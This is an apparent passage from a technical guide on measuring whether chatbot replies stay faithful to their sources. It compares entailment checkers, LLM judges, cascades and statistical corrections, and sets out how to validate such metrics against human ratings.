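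However, metrics with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three LLM judges on the 84 ratings where a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable because the human raters often disagreed about them. The ratings also cover general quality rather than faithfulness specifically, though more than half of the sets they come from contain dialogue. A small entailment checker may have less in common with an LLM judge than Jev does, but neither study tested one.

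### Weighted scores

Suppose the checker's score and the judge's score each equal the true degree of support plus a random error. If the errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the average of the two scores has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), averaging halves the variance. With ρ = 0.8, it removes only a tenth.

A developer can also learn the weights from human ratings. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, did this with about 100 rated examples for each of four tasks. They combined an LLM judge's scores with measures of word overlap, similarity of meaning, and exact matches with a reference answer. They also converted texts into graphs of who did what and compared the graphs. The method they used to combine these, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate learned curve for each metric:

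fused score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here x₁ to x_k are the metrics' scores and b is a constant. A curve is more flexible than a fixed weight because it lets a metric matter a lot at low scores and hardly at all at high ones. The table shows the correlation with human ratings.

| Task | Best single metric | Fused metric |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to questions | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.659 | 0.795 |
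| Answers to questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of a conversation | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Only the gain on long answers is large. For questions about a conversation, even a test on all 100 rated answers would give the fused result a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.64, which includes the single metric's 0.461. The actual test was smaller because Malin and colleagues set aside only part of the ratings for it. The single-metric figures match those they report for the full set of ratings, so the two columns probably don't cover the same answers.

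The conversational task also differs from checking a chatbot. The model read a transcript of other people talking and answered one question about it, and raters compared its answer with a reference answer. The best single metric only tested whether the answer contained the reference. None of the metrics being combined was an entailment checker, so the study doesn't show whether adding one to a judge helps. The ensembles described earlier aren't encouraging either. Kulkarni and colleagues' ensemble did no better on average than its judge alone, and Faujdar and Kadvani's relied on a quirk of HaluEval.

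### A worked cascade

In a cascade, the checker scores every turn, and the developer sets two thresholds. Turns that score above the upper threshold pass, turns that score below the lower one are flagged, and the rest go to the judge. A high contradiction probability is a good reason to flag a turn without sending it to the judge, because Steen and colleagues found that nearly everything their checker classified as a contradiction was unfaithful.

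The following numbers are invented. Of 10,000 assistant turns, 500 are unfaithful.

| Checker's decision | Turns | Unfaithful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Flag | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Send to judge | 4,700 | 180 | 4,520 |

The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92. Of the turns it receives, it correctly flags 0.85 × 180 = 153 and wrongly flags 0.08 × 4,520 ≈ 362. For the whole cascade,

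sensitivity = (270 + 153) / 500 ≈ 85%

precision = 423 / (423 + 30 + 362) ≈ 52%

If the judge scored all 10,000 turns, it would correctly flag 425 and wrongly flag 760. Its sensitivity would also be 85%, but its precision would be only 36%, and it would need more than twice as many calls.

The cascade's higher precision depends on the two metrics making different mistakes. The judge would have wrongly flagged 396 of the 4,950 faithful turns that the checker cleared, but the cascade never sends it those turns. If all 760 of the judge's false alarms were instead on turns where the checker was uncertain, the cascade would have 790 false alarms and a precision of 35%, no better than the judge alone.

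The 50 unfaithful turns that the checker cleared are a more serious problem. The judge never receives them, so even with a perfect judge, the cascade's sensitivity can't exceed 90%. Nothing in the cascade's output reveals these errors, so people need to check a random sample of cleared turns, and the sample can't be very small. If one in 100 cleared turns is unfaithful, a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no errors, compared with about 5% for a reviewer who checks 300.

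The example also assumes that the judge is as good on uncertain turns as on others, which is probably too optimistic. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 4,850 items, mostly answers to single questions. GPT-6 Astra was right on 94.4% of the items where Jev was confident but on only 75.0% of the others. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 70% on the turns it received, the cascade's sensitivity would be 79%, below the 85% of a judge that scored every turn.

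A real screening step can also let through far more errors than the invented one. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model on features such as word overlap and matching numbers, then tested it on 2,700 single replies from RAGTruth. In the half it rated safest, 14.1% of replies were unfaithful, compared with 34.9% overall. That half therefore contained about a fifth of all the unfaithful replies, which would limit a cascade's sensitivity to about 80%. For replies that turned tables of data into text, 53.6% of the "safest" half were unfaithful, so clearing them automatically would make no sense.

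### How well cascades have worked

Li and colleagues combined the two metrics in a cascade, which they tested on HaluEval's single questions. They accepted Jev's verdict on an answer when its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6's. GPT-6 judged only 17% of the 3,000 answers, and the cascade kept 99.8% of GPT-6's 88.4% accuracy at a fifth of the cost. Many of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels in HaluEval. A member of the team reviewed 26 answers on which both models disagreed with the benchmark's label and found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of them.

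Liu, Xue and colleagues built cascades entirely from decision models. On the RAGTruth replies, Perplexity's Decider made the first decision and Jev replaced its least confident verdicts. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about 2 points above either the Decider or GPT-6 Sol alone. The researchers chose the share of replies to pass to Jev using the same data they tested on, but choosing it on separate data lowered the score by at most about half a point.

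A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the Decider alone on these replies, because two weaker models could outvote it. For contradictions within a single text, no cascade beat the Decider, which scored 3.9 points below GPT-6 Sol. That task is the closest in the study to detecting self-contradiction in dialogue, but it used documents and reasoning steps rather than conversations.

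The results on dialogue are weaker. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades from Jev to an LLM judge on four sets of dialogue ratings, three for single replies and one for whole conversations. The cascades ranged from 7.3 points less accurate than the best single judge to 0.8 points more accurate. Those that matched the best LLM judge cost 31% to 78% as much. Cascades therefore seem useful mainly for saving money rather than improving accuracy, and how well they score faithfulness over several turns is still unknown.

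### Dividing the work

An LLM and an entailment checker can do different jobs, in which case combining them doesn't depend on their making different mistakes. Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation describes one version for single replies, in which an LLM extracts the claims and HHEM-2.1-Open tests each one. HHEM-2.1-Open is a free version of Vectara's checker that runs on an ordinary processor.

This design saves less than a cascade might, because every turn still needs an LLM call to extract the claims. The models' errors also accumulate. If the LLM leaves out 10% of the unsupported claims and the checker misses 15% of the rest, the system finds only 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of all unsupported claims.

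DeepEval, an open-source testing tool, applies a similar division to whole conversations, using Jev instead of an entailment checker. Its *Turn Faithfulness* documentation describes the hybrid mode as follows.

1. The software groups the conversation into overlapping windows of up to ten turns.
2. An LLM extracts facts from the sources and claims from the assistant's turns.
3. Jev answers one yes-or-no question about each claim. A claim counts as truthful if P(yes) is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline in between.
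4. The software divides the number of truthful claims by the total for each window, then averages the results over the conversation.

The LLM takes over a decision only when a call to Jev fails, not when a claim falls in the borderline band. A developer who wanted a cascade could send the borderline claims to a stronger judge.

The LLM-only version of the metric checks whether a claim contradicts the source, not whether the source supports it, and by default DeepEval doesn't penalise claims it can't verify either way. If the hybrid mode treats borderline claims the same way, an invented refund period might not lower the score. A developer who wants strict faithfulness should turn on the penalty for ambiguous claims and test the metric with a few invented details.

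The default pass mark for the average is 0.5, so a conversation with one serious mistake could easily pass. A developer should also look at the verdicts on individual claims.

DeepEval can also run without an LLM. Jev then receives the whole conversation and answers three questions about it, and the score is a weighted average of the answers. This avoids extraction errors, but the result no longer shows which claim was wrong.

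### Reviewing disagreements

When two yes-or-no metrics disagree about a turn, exactly one of them is wrong, so reviewing these turns is a quick way to find where each metric fails. For example, if reviewers find that the checker is usually wrong about replies containing apologies, the developer can remove apologies before checking.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between metrics to build *FaithBench*, a benchmark of 660 summaries. They ran three trained checkers and two GPT judges on summaries by ten LLMs, and kept the source passages where these metrics disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Experts then labelled the summaries. The 12 metrics tested on them had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, including 51% for the large checker from *TRUE* and 56% for GPT-4o.

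These figures are weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose difficult ones. For the same reason, a developer can't estimate a chatbot's error rate from disputed turns alone. If reviewers found that 40% of the disputed hotel replies were unfaithful, the share among all replies could still be 5%.

Disputed cases can be hard for people too. In Bao and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose considerably only after the annotators discussed their differences. It would therefore be better to have two reviewers for each disputed turn, with time to discuss it, than one.

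Reviewing only the turns where the metrics disagree will miss mistakes that both make. If the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study are typical, these shared mistakes may include many of the most confident ones. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the turns that both metrics passed.

### Cost, speed and reproducibility

In Li and colleagues' timing test, GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments and typically took 1.89 seconds for each. At that price, judging all 10,000 turns in the worked example would cost about $122. Judging only the 4,700 uncertain turns would cost about $57, plus the small cost of running the checker. Long conversations would cost more because the judge has to process the history each time. A weighted score doesn't save money, because both metrics run on every turn.

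A simple model can be a better choice than an entailment checker for the fast first step of a cascade. The simple model in *RAGScope* took 6 milliseconds per reply on an ordinary processor and had an AUC of 0.798. A small DeBERTa checker took 146 milliseconds and had an AUC of 0.560, and HHEM took 223 milliseconds and had an AUC of 0.655. Both checkers scored whole replies and received only part of a long source, so they might do better on separate claims with all the relevant evidence. Still, a developer should compare a checker with plain word overlap before building a cascade around it.

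Small models can also make results easier to reproduce. A checker that runs on the developer's own computer, with fixed weights and no random steps, should give the same score every time. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's checks, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items. In a cascade, this variation affects only the turns that reach the judge. The developer should still record the thresholds and which model and version decided each turn, because an update to a hosted judge could change the results even if the chatbot stays the same.

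### Weights and thresholds on new data

Settings that work on one dataset can fail badly on another. On a collection of 14,900 answers from six sources, a version of the *RAGScope* model had an AUC of 0.879 when its training data included all six. When the researchers trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth, its average AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. Counting the answer's words that were missing from the source text, which requires no training, averaged 0.644. The model had apparently learned how answers and labels were related in particular datasets rather than a general sign of unfaithfulness.

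Training on a small number of labelled answers from the new source helped. With 50 of these and none from the other sources, the AUC was 0.665, and with 200 it was 0.685. That is only slightly better than counting missing words, so a developer without labels from the new source would do better to start with a simple untrained score.

Thresholds have the same problem. Li and colleagues chose one for a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 using 96 labelled pairs of answers. On new pairs from one benchmark, the cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 alone, but on another it was 4.8 points less accurate. They recommend a stricter rule that allows for the small number of labels. For each labelled item i, let d_i be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The developer then picks the cheapest threshold for which

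d̄ − 1.645 · s/√n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the mean of the d_i, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of items. The rule requires even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy to stay within two points. With about 100 labels, it reduced the risk of losing more than that from about 45% to about 5%.

For a chatbot that is rarely unfaithful, this rule isn't enough. If 5% of turns are unfaithful, a random sample of 100 turns contains about five unfaithful ones. Suppose the strong judge flags all five, while the cascade misses two of them but avoids five of the judge's false alarms. The cascade is then three points more accurate and satisfies the rule, although its sensitivity on the sample is 60%. The developer therefore needs to label extra unfaithful turns and set a separate limit on how many the cascade may miss.

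## How should either metric be validated against human ratings?

The weights and thresholds in the previous section depend on human labels, so mistakes in the labels carry over to the metric. Labels for dialogue are often debatable and sometimes wrong, and a developer needs to know how often before using them to validate a metric.

### How well people agree

Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students relabel 227 turns from the BEGIN, FaithDial, AIS and FADE benchmarks. The students' labels differed from the original labels on 60 turns (26.4%), mostly because the students found unsupported content that the original annotators had accepted.

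| Original label | Students' finding | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | 30 |
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | 137 |
| Faithful | Contains an unsupported or contradicted claim | 34 |
| Faithful | Mainly opinion or uncertainty | 18 |
| Unfaithful | Supported once earlier turns count as evidence | 6 |
| Either | Garbled text | 2 |

If opinions don't need support, the 18 turns in the fourth row aren't errors, but the 34 in the third row are. They make up 41% of the 82 turns that were labeled faithful in the benchmarks and that the students could read. A metric that correctly flagged all 34 and passed the other 48 would get a specificity of only 59% on the original labels. The share of wrong labels is probably lower in the full benchmarks, because the researchers deliberately included conversations in which VISTA had found contradictions or refusals.

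The students labelled individual claims, not whole turns. DeepSeek-V3 listed the claims in each turn, and the students could add, edit or delete them before labelling each one. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.832, which is high, although it covers only claims that more than one student listed. Lewis and colleagues think the students may have found extra errors because the lists made them look more closely, but acknowledge that different instructions could also be the reason. People who start from a model's list may also overlook claims that the model left out. The work was fairly cheap, as each student received $200 for under seven hours of labelling.

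Agreement was lower in DialFact, where Gupta and colleagues collected extra labels for about a tenth of the replies. Alpha for whether the evidence supports the reply was 0.68 for human-written replies and 0.58 for machine-generated ones. Alpha was 0.49 for whether a reply contains any checkable fact. One difficult reply called Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time, which could be an opinion or a factual claim.

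Only about one reply in eight has no checkable fact, so with an alpha of 0.49, two annotators would still agree on nearly nine replies in ten. But when one of them decided that a reply contained no fact, the other would do the same only about 55% of the time. Entailment checkers make many of their mistakes on small talk, and a developer can't measure those mistakes well with labels this uncertain.

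Instructions can settle many such cases in advance. The hotel's annotators need to know whether "sorry" requires support, whether an invented stay at the hotel does, whether the user's booking dates count as evidence, and how to label a reply that declines to answer. Labelling each claim also reveals disagreements that a label for the whole turn would hide. If one annotator objects only to an invented refund period and another only to a wrong deadline, both will label the turn unfaithful even though each missed the error the other found.

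### A procedure for testing a metric

The same steps work for an entailment checker and an LLM judge.

1. **Define what needs support.** Try the instructions on a few turns, and revise them where annotators disagree.
2. **Sample different positions and errors.** Include early and late turns, invented details, contradicted claims and corrections of earlier mistakes. Label self-contradiction separately from faithfulness.
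3. **Use several annotators.** At least three people should label each turn without seeing the metric's verdict, which the people checking RankJudge's labels could see. Measure their agreement before they discuss the difficult cases.
4. **Tune on separate data.** Choose the threshold or the judge's prompt on one set of conversations and test it on another, as Faujdar and Kadvani did for their thresholds. All turns from a conversation belong in the same set.
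5. **Report sensitivity and specificity.** Give both for the whole sample, and for early and late turns if there are enough labels.
6. **Resample whole conversations** to calculate the uncertainty, because turns in the same conversation aren't independent.

A developer needs both figures because metrics with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes, as Perplexity's Decider and GPT-6 Sol did on RAGTruth. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports another such pair from a test of two GPT models and three trained checkers on summaries, answers and other document-based texts. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while a 7-billion-parameter checker had nearly the reverse rates. A hotel would prefer the metric that catches more unsupported claims if it mainly wants to block false cancellation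 terms, and the one that accepts more supported claims if it mainly wants to avoid blocking good replies.

Godbole and Jia also recommend sampling texts that vary in their word overlap with the source. The metrics they tested often accepted unsupported claims that copied much of the source's wording, and often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. A sample of mostly close copies would hide the second problem.

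### Adjusting for how the turns were chosen

To find enough errors, a developer can label extra turns that the metric has flagged, as long as the calculation corrects for this oversampling. Suppose a metric flags 1,000 of 10,000 turns, and annotators label 200 flagged turns and 200 passed ones.

| Metric's verdict | All turns | Labelled | Found unfaithful | Estimated unfaithful in all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
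| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Passed | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 180 |

Each passed turn in the sample represents 45 turns, and each flagged turn represents five. Weighting the labelled turns accordingly lowers sensitivity from 94% (60/64) to 62.5% (300/480) and raises specificity from 58% to 93%.

Even the weighted sensitivity is uncertain because it depends heavily on the four errors found among the passed turns. The 95% interval for the error rate among passed turns runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, which would put sensitivity between about 40% and 81%. The developer should label more passed turns, even though most will be fine.

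### How precise is a small check?

Researchers sometimes validate a judge with very few labels. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to compare replies that chatbots wrote with full and shortened conversation histories. One author checked 80 of the judge's verdicts on general quality and agreed with 74 (92.5%). A faithfulness check of this size would be just as imprecise.

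A suitable 95% interval for such a share is Wilson's, where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of verdicts and z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The author agreed with 74 of the judge's 80 verdicts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 97% for the agreement rate. The sample contained only 20 verdicts for each of four chatbots. If the author had agreed with 18 of the 20 for one chatbot, its interval would run from 70% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether the judge works equally well for all four.

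The interval accounts only for sampling error in which verdicts the author checked. With one annotator, we can't estimate how often a second would have disagreed. *TRUE* and most other benchmarks at least have labels from people who didn't design the metric being tested.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), relies on the central limit theorem and works badly for small samples. If the author had agreed with all 80 verdicts, the formula would have given an interval of zero width, as if the judge could never be wrong. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for samples smaller than a few hundred.

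Both formulas also assume independent observations, but one misunderstanding can spoil several turns in a conversation. If each conversation contributes m labelled turns, and the correlation between errors in the same conversation is ρ, the variance is larger than for independent turns by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight turns per conversation and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 400 turns from 50 conversations carry about as much information as 129 independent turns. Repeated answers to the same question raise a related problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the claim that accounting for this grouping can make standard errors more than three times as large.

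To resample whole conversations, the software draws 50 conversations at random, with replacement, from the 50 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every labelled turn in each, recalculates sensitivity and specificity, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its 95% interval. When comparing two metrics, the developer should calculate both on the same draws, because a difficult conversation can lower both scores.

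### Correcting the share of flagged turns

A developer who knows a metric's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate how many turns are really unfaithful. Let π be the true share of unfaithful turns, f the flagged share, and Se and Sp the metric's sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from unfaithful turns that the metric catches and faithful turns that it wrongly flags:

f = Se · π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

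Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical testing in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and works out its uncertainty.

Take the plain entailment checker that Faujdar and Kadvani tested on HaluEval's dialogue replies. It had a sensitivity of 0.78, and its precision implies a specificity of about 0.48. If 10% of the hotel's turns are unfaithful and the checker makes mistakes at the same rates, it flags

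0.78 × 0.10 + 0.52 × 0.90 ≈ 0.546

or about 55% of turns. Only 7.8 of these 54.6 points come from unfaithful turns, so about one flag in seven is right. The correction recovers the true rate:

(0.546 + 0.48 − 1) / (0.78 + 0.48 − 1) = 0.026 / 0.26 = 10%

However, dividing by 0.26 multiplies any sampling error in the flagged share by almost four. With 1,000 independent turns, the standard error of that share is 1.6 percentage points, and the correction raises it to 6.1. The 95% interval would then run from zero to about 22%, even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly.

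HaluEval's sample had slightly more faithful replies than hallucinated ones. Allowing for this puts the checker's specificity nearer 0.50 than 0.48, which raises the corrected rate from 10% to 16%. If the checker flagged only 50% of the turns, a specificity of 0.48 would give an impossible corrected rate of −8%.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their interval. If people have labelled m₁ unfaithful and m₀ faithful turns to measure the error rates, and the metric scores another n turns, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

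[f(1 − f)/n + π² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The formula also shows which turns are most useful to label. When few turns are unfaithful, errors in the specificity estimate affect the estimated overall rate far more than errors in the sensitivity estimate, because most turns are faithful. In the hotel example, the most precise estimate of the overall rate would need about 11 labelled faithful turns for every unfaithful one. A developer who also wants to know how many errors the metric misses needs a larger share of unfaithful turns.

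In simulations with an imperfect judge, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

But a developer could also use the same human labels to estimate the rate directly, without a metric. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise result, assuming that the metric can score an unlimited number of turns. If its sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the true rate has to lie within

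½ ± √(½ − 1 / [4(2q − 1)²])

At q = 0.9, the range is 17% to 83%. For a chatbot that is unfaithful in 5% of turns, both sensitivity and specificity would have to be about 96%. None of the seven LLM judges tested on people's preferences in Chatbot Arena met the condition. So for a chatbot that makes few mistakes, this correction is often a poor use of human labels.

### When error rates differ between chatbots

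The correction assumes that the metric makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled turns as on the new ones. It still works if the share of unfaithful turns changes, but not if the turns become easier or harder to judge, which often happens when a developer uses one set of labels to compare two chatbots.

Suppose two hotel chatbots are each unfaithful in 5% of turns, and a checker catches 80% of the unfaithful turns from both. It passes 90% of the faithful turns from the first chatbot, whose replies are short and plain, but only 70% from the second, which makes more small talk. The checker therefore flags 13.5% of the first chatbot's turns and 32.5% of the second's. If the developer corrects both flag rates using error rates measured only on the first chatbot, the estimates are 5% and 32%. This correction widens the gap from 19 points to 27, even though the two chatbots are equally faithful.

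*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but uncorrected scores from a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

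The correction's divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was a warning sign beforehand. It was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting the divisor for each model and the difference between the two, all with intervals. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a good correction. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were almost equally accurate.

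Godbole and Jia tried the same correction on faithfulness labels from RAGTruth. They measured one checker's error rates on the output of one LLM, then used them to estimate how often five other LLMs were unfaithful. As an alternative, they tried changing the checker's threshold. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Texts | No correction | Corrected rate | Threshold that best matches the human error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
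|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction made three of the four estimates worse. It did especially badly when the researchers measured the error rates on the most faithful LLM, which had produced few unsupported claims to learn from. In that case, the average error on the CNN/DM summaries was 65.6 points, compared with 4.5 without correction.

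The most reliable method was to choose the threshold at which the share of outputs the checker flagged came closest to the error rate found by human raters. At that threshold, false alarms and missed errors roughly cancel out, so the total number of flags is about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. The same threshold may not be good for blocking replies, and it may stop working if the chatbot's error rate changes a lot.

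Wrong error rates can also lead to wrong rankings. On datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems on average, and the 7-billion-parameter checker misjudged 20%. A metric misjudged a pair when it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. No metric completely reversed a significant difference. The texts were mostly summaries and answers, so the figures for dialogue could be higher or lower.

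The errors grew when Godbole and Jia combined claims into whole responses. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8. A developer who reports how many conversations contain an error should therefore validate that figure directly instead of inferring it from accuracy on single claims.

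### Adding a metric to a human sample

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the metric only to make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any kind of machine prediction, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For a yes-or-no metric, one version of the estimate is

π̂ = h + λ(f_all − f_lab)

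Here h is the share of labelled turns that people called unfaithful, f_lab is the share of those turns that the metric flagged, and f_all is the share it flagged among the unlabelled turns. The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets. If the metric flagged a smaller share of the labelled turns than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably also contains slightly too few unfaithful turns, and the second term corrects for this.

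Suppose people find 20 unfaithful turns in a random sample of 200, so h is 10%. The entailment checker flags 52% of the sample and 54.6% of the unlabelled turns. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12.6%, and with λ = 0.09 it is 10.2%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the metric itself is biased. But a badly chosen λ can make it less precise. With plenty of unlabelled turns, the best value is

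λ = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1) / [f(1 − f)]

which is about 0.09 for this checker. A metric that does no better than guessing gets a λ of zero, so the estimate falls back on the human labels.

The table compares the methods for a chatbot that is unfaithful in 10% of turns, with 200 randomly chosen turns labelled and a very large number unlabelled. The judge, the invented one from the worked cascade, has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92. The figures are approximate standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the formulas above assuming that turns are independent.

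| Method | With the entailment checker | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Corrected rate | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The checker adds the equivalent of at most about five extra human labels, while the judge adds about 135. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the corrected rate in large samples, so the gap between the two methods isn't specific to this example.

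In return, the labelled turns must be a random sample of the turns the developer wants to measure, or the calculation must reweight them. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the share of unfaithful turns differs between the two sets. For instance, suppose a chatbot's true rate of unfaithful turns is 10%, but the rate among the labelled turns is 30% because the developer added difficult cases. With λ = 1, the estimate using the judge in the table would be 14.6%. The corrected rate would still be right, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed.

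Comparing two chatbots also requires labelled turns from both. Even with those labels, a weak judge can distort the estimated difference between them. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true difference.

### Can a metric replace an annotator?

A developer may want to know whether an LLM judge can take over labelling from people. High agreement with the majority label isn't enough to show this, because individual people don't always agree with the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the LLM with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 labelled items.

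1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare how well the LLM and the left-out annotator agree with the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's success rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε. The margin favours the LLM because it is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
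5. Accept the LLM if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose two annotators call a hotel reply unfaithful, a third calls it faithful, and the judge calls it unfaithful. If the third annotator is left out, the judge does better because it agrees with both remaining annotators, while the third agrees with neither. If one of the other two is left out, that annotator and the judge tie because they gave the same label.

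At least one LLM passed Calderon and colleagues' test with some prompt on nine of the ten datasets they tried. The test doesn't require an LLM, so a developer could also run it on an entailment checker's yes-or-no verdicts.

The basic version can give a misleading result when unfaithful turns are rare. Suppose three annotators label 100 turns and all agree that five are unfaithful. A judge that never flags anything loses on those five turns and ties on the other 95. With a margin of 0.1, it would pass the test against every annotator. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels. A developer testing faithfulness should use that version or add more unfaithful turns.

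The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical for a large set of conversations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its software repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one with the LLM's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. By default, the LLM passes if the test shows that it increases disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%. With human agreement of 0.49, as on DialFact's question about checkable facts, the mixed panel's alpha could fall to about 0.44.

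This version would reject the judge that never flags anything. The annotators in that example agree perfectly, so the margin is zero and any new disagreement counts against the judge. In tests on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Results depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators agree too little to give an LLM a standard to match.

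Neither test can correct mistakes that the annotators share. If the people labelling the hotel's turns had been as lenient as the original annotators in Lewis and colleagues' study, a judge that flagged the 34 overlooked errors would have disagreed with them each time, and a less accurate judge might have passed instead.
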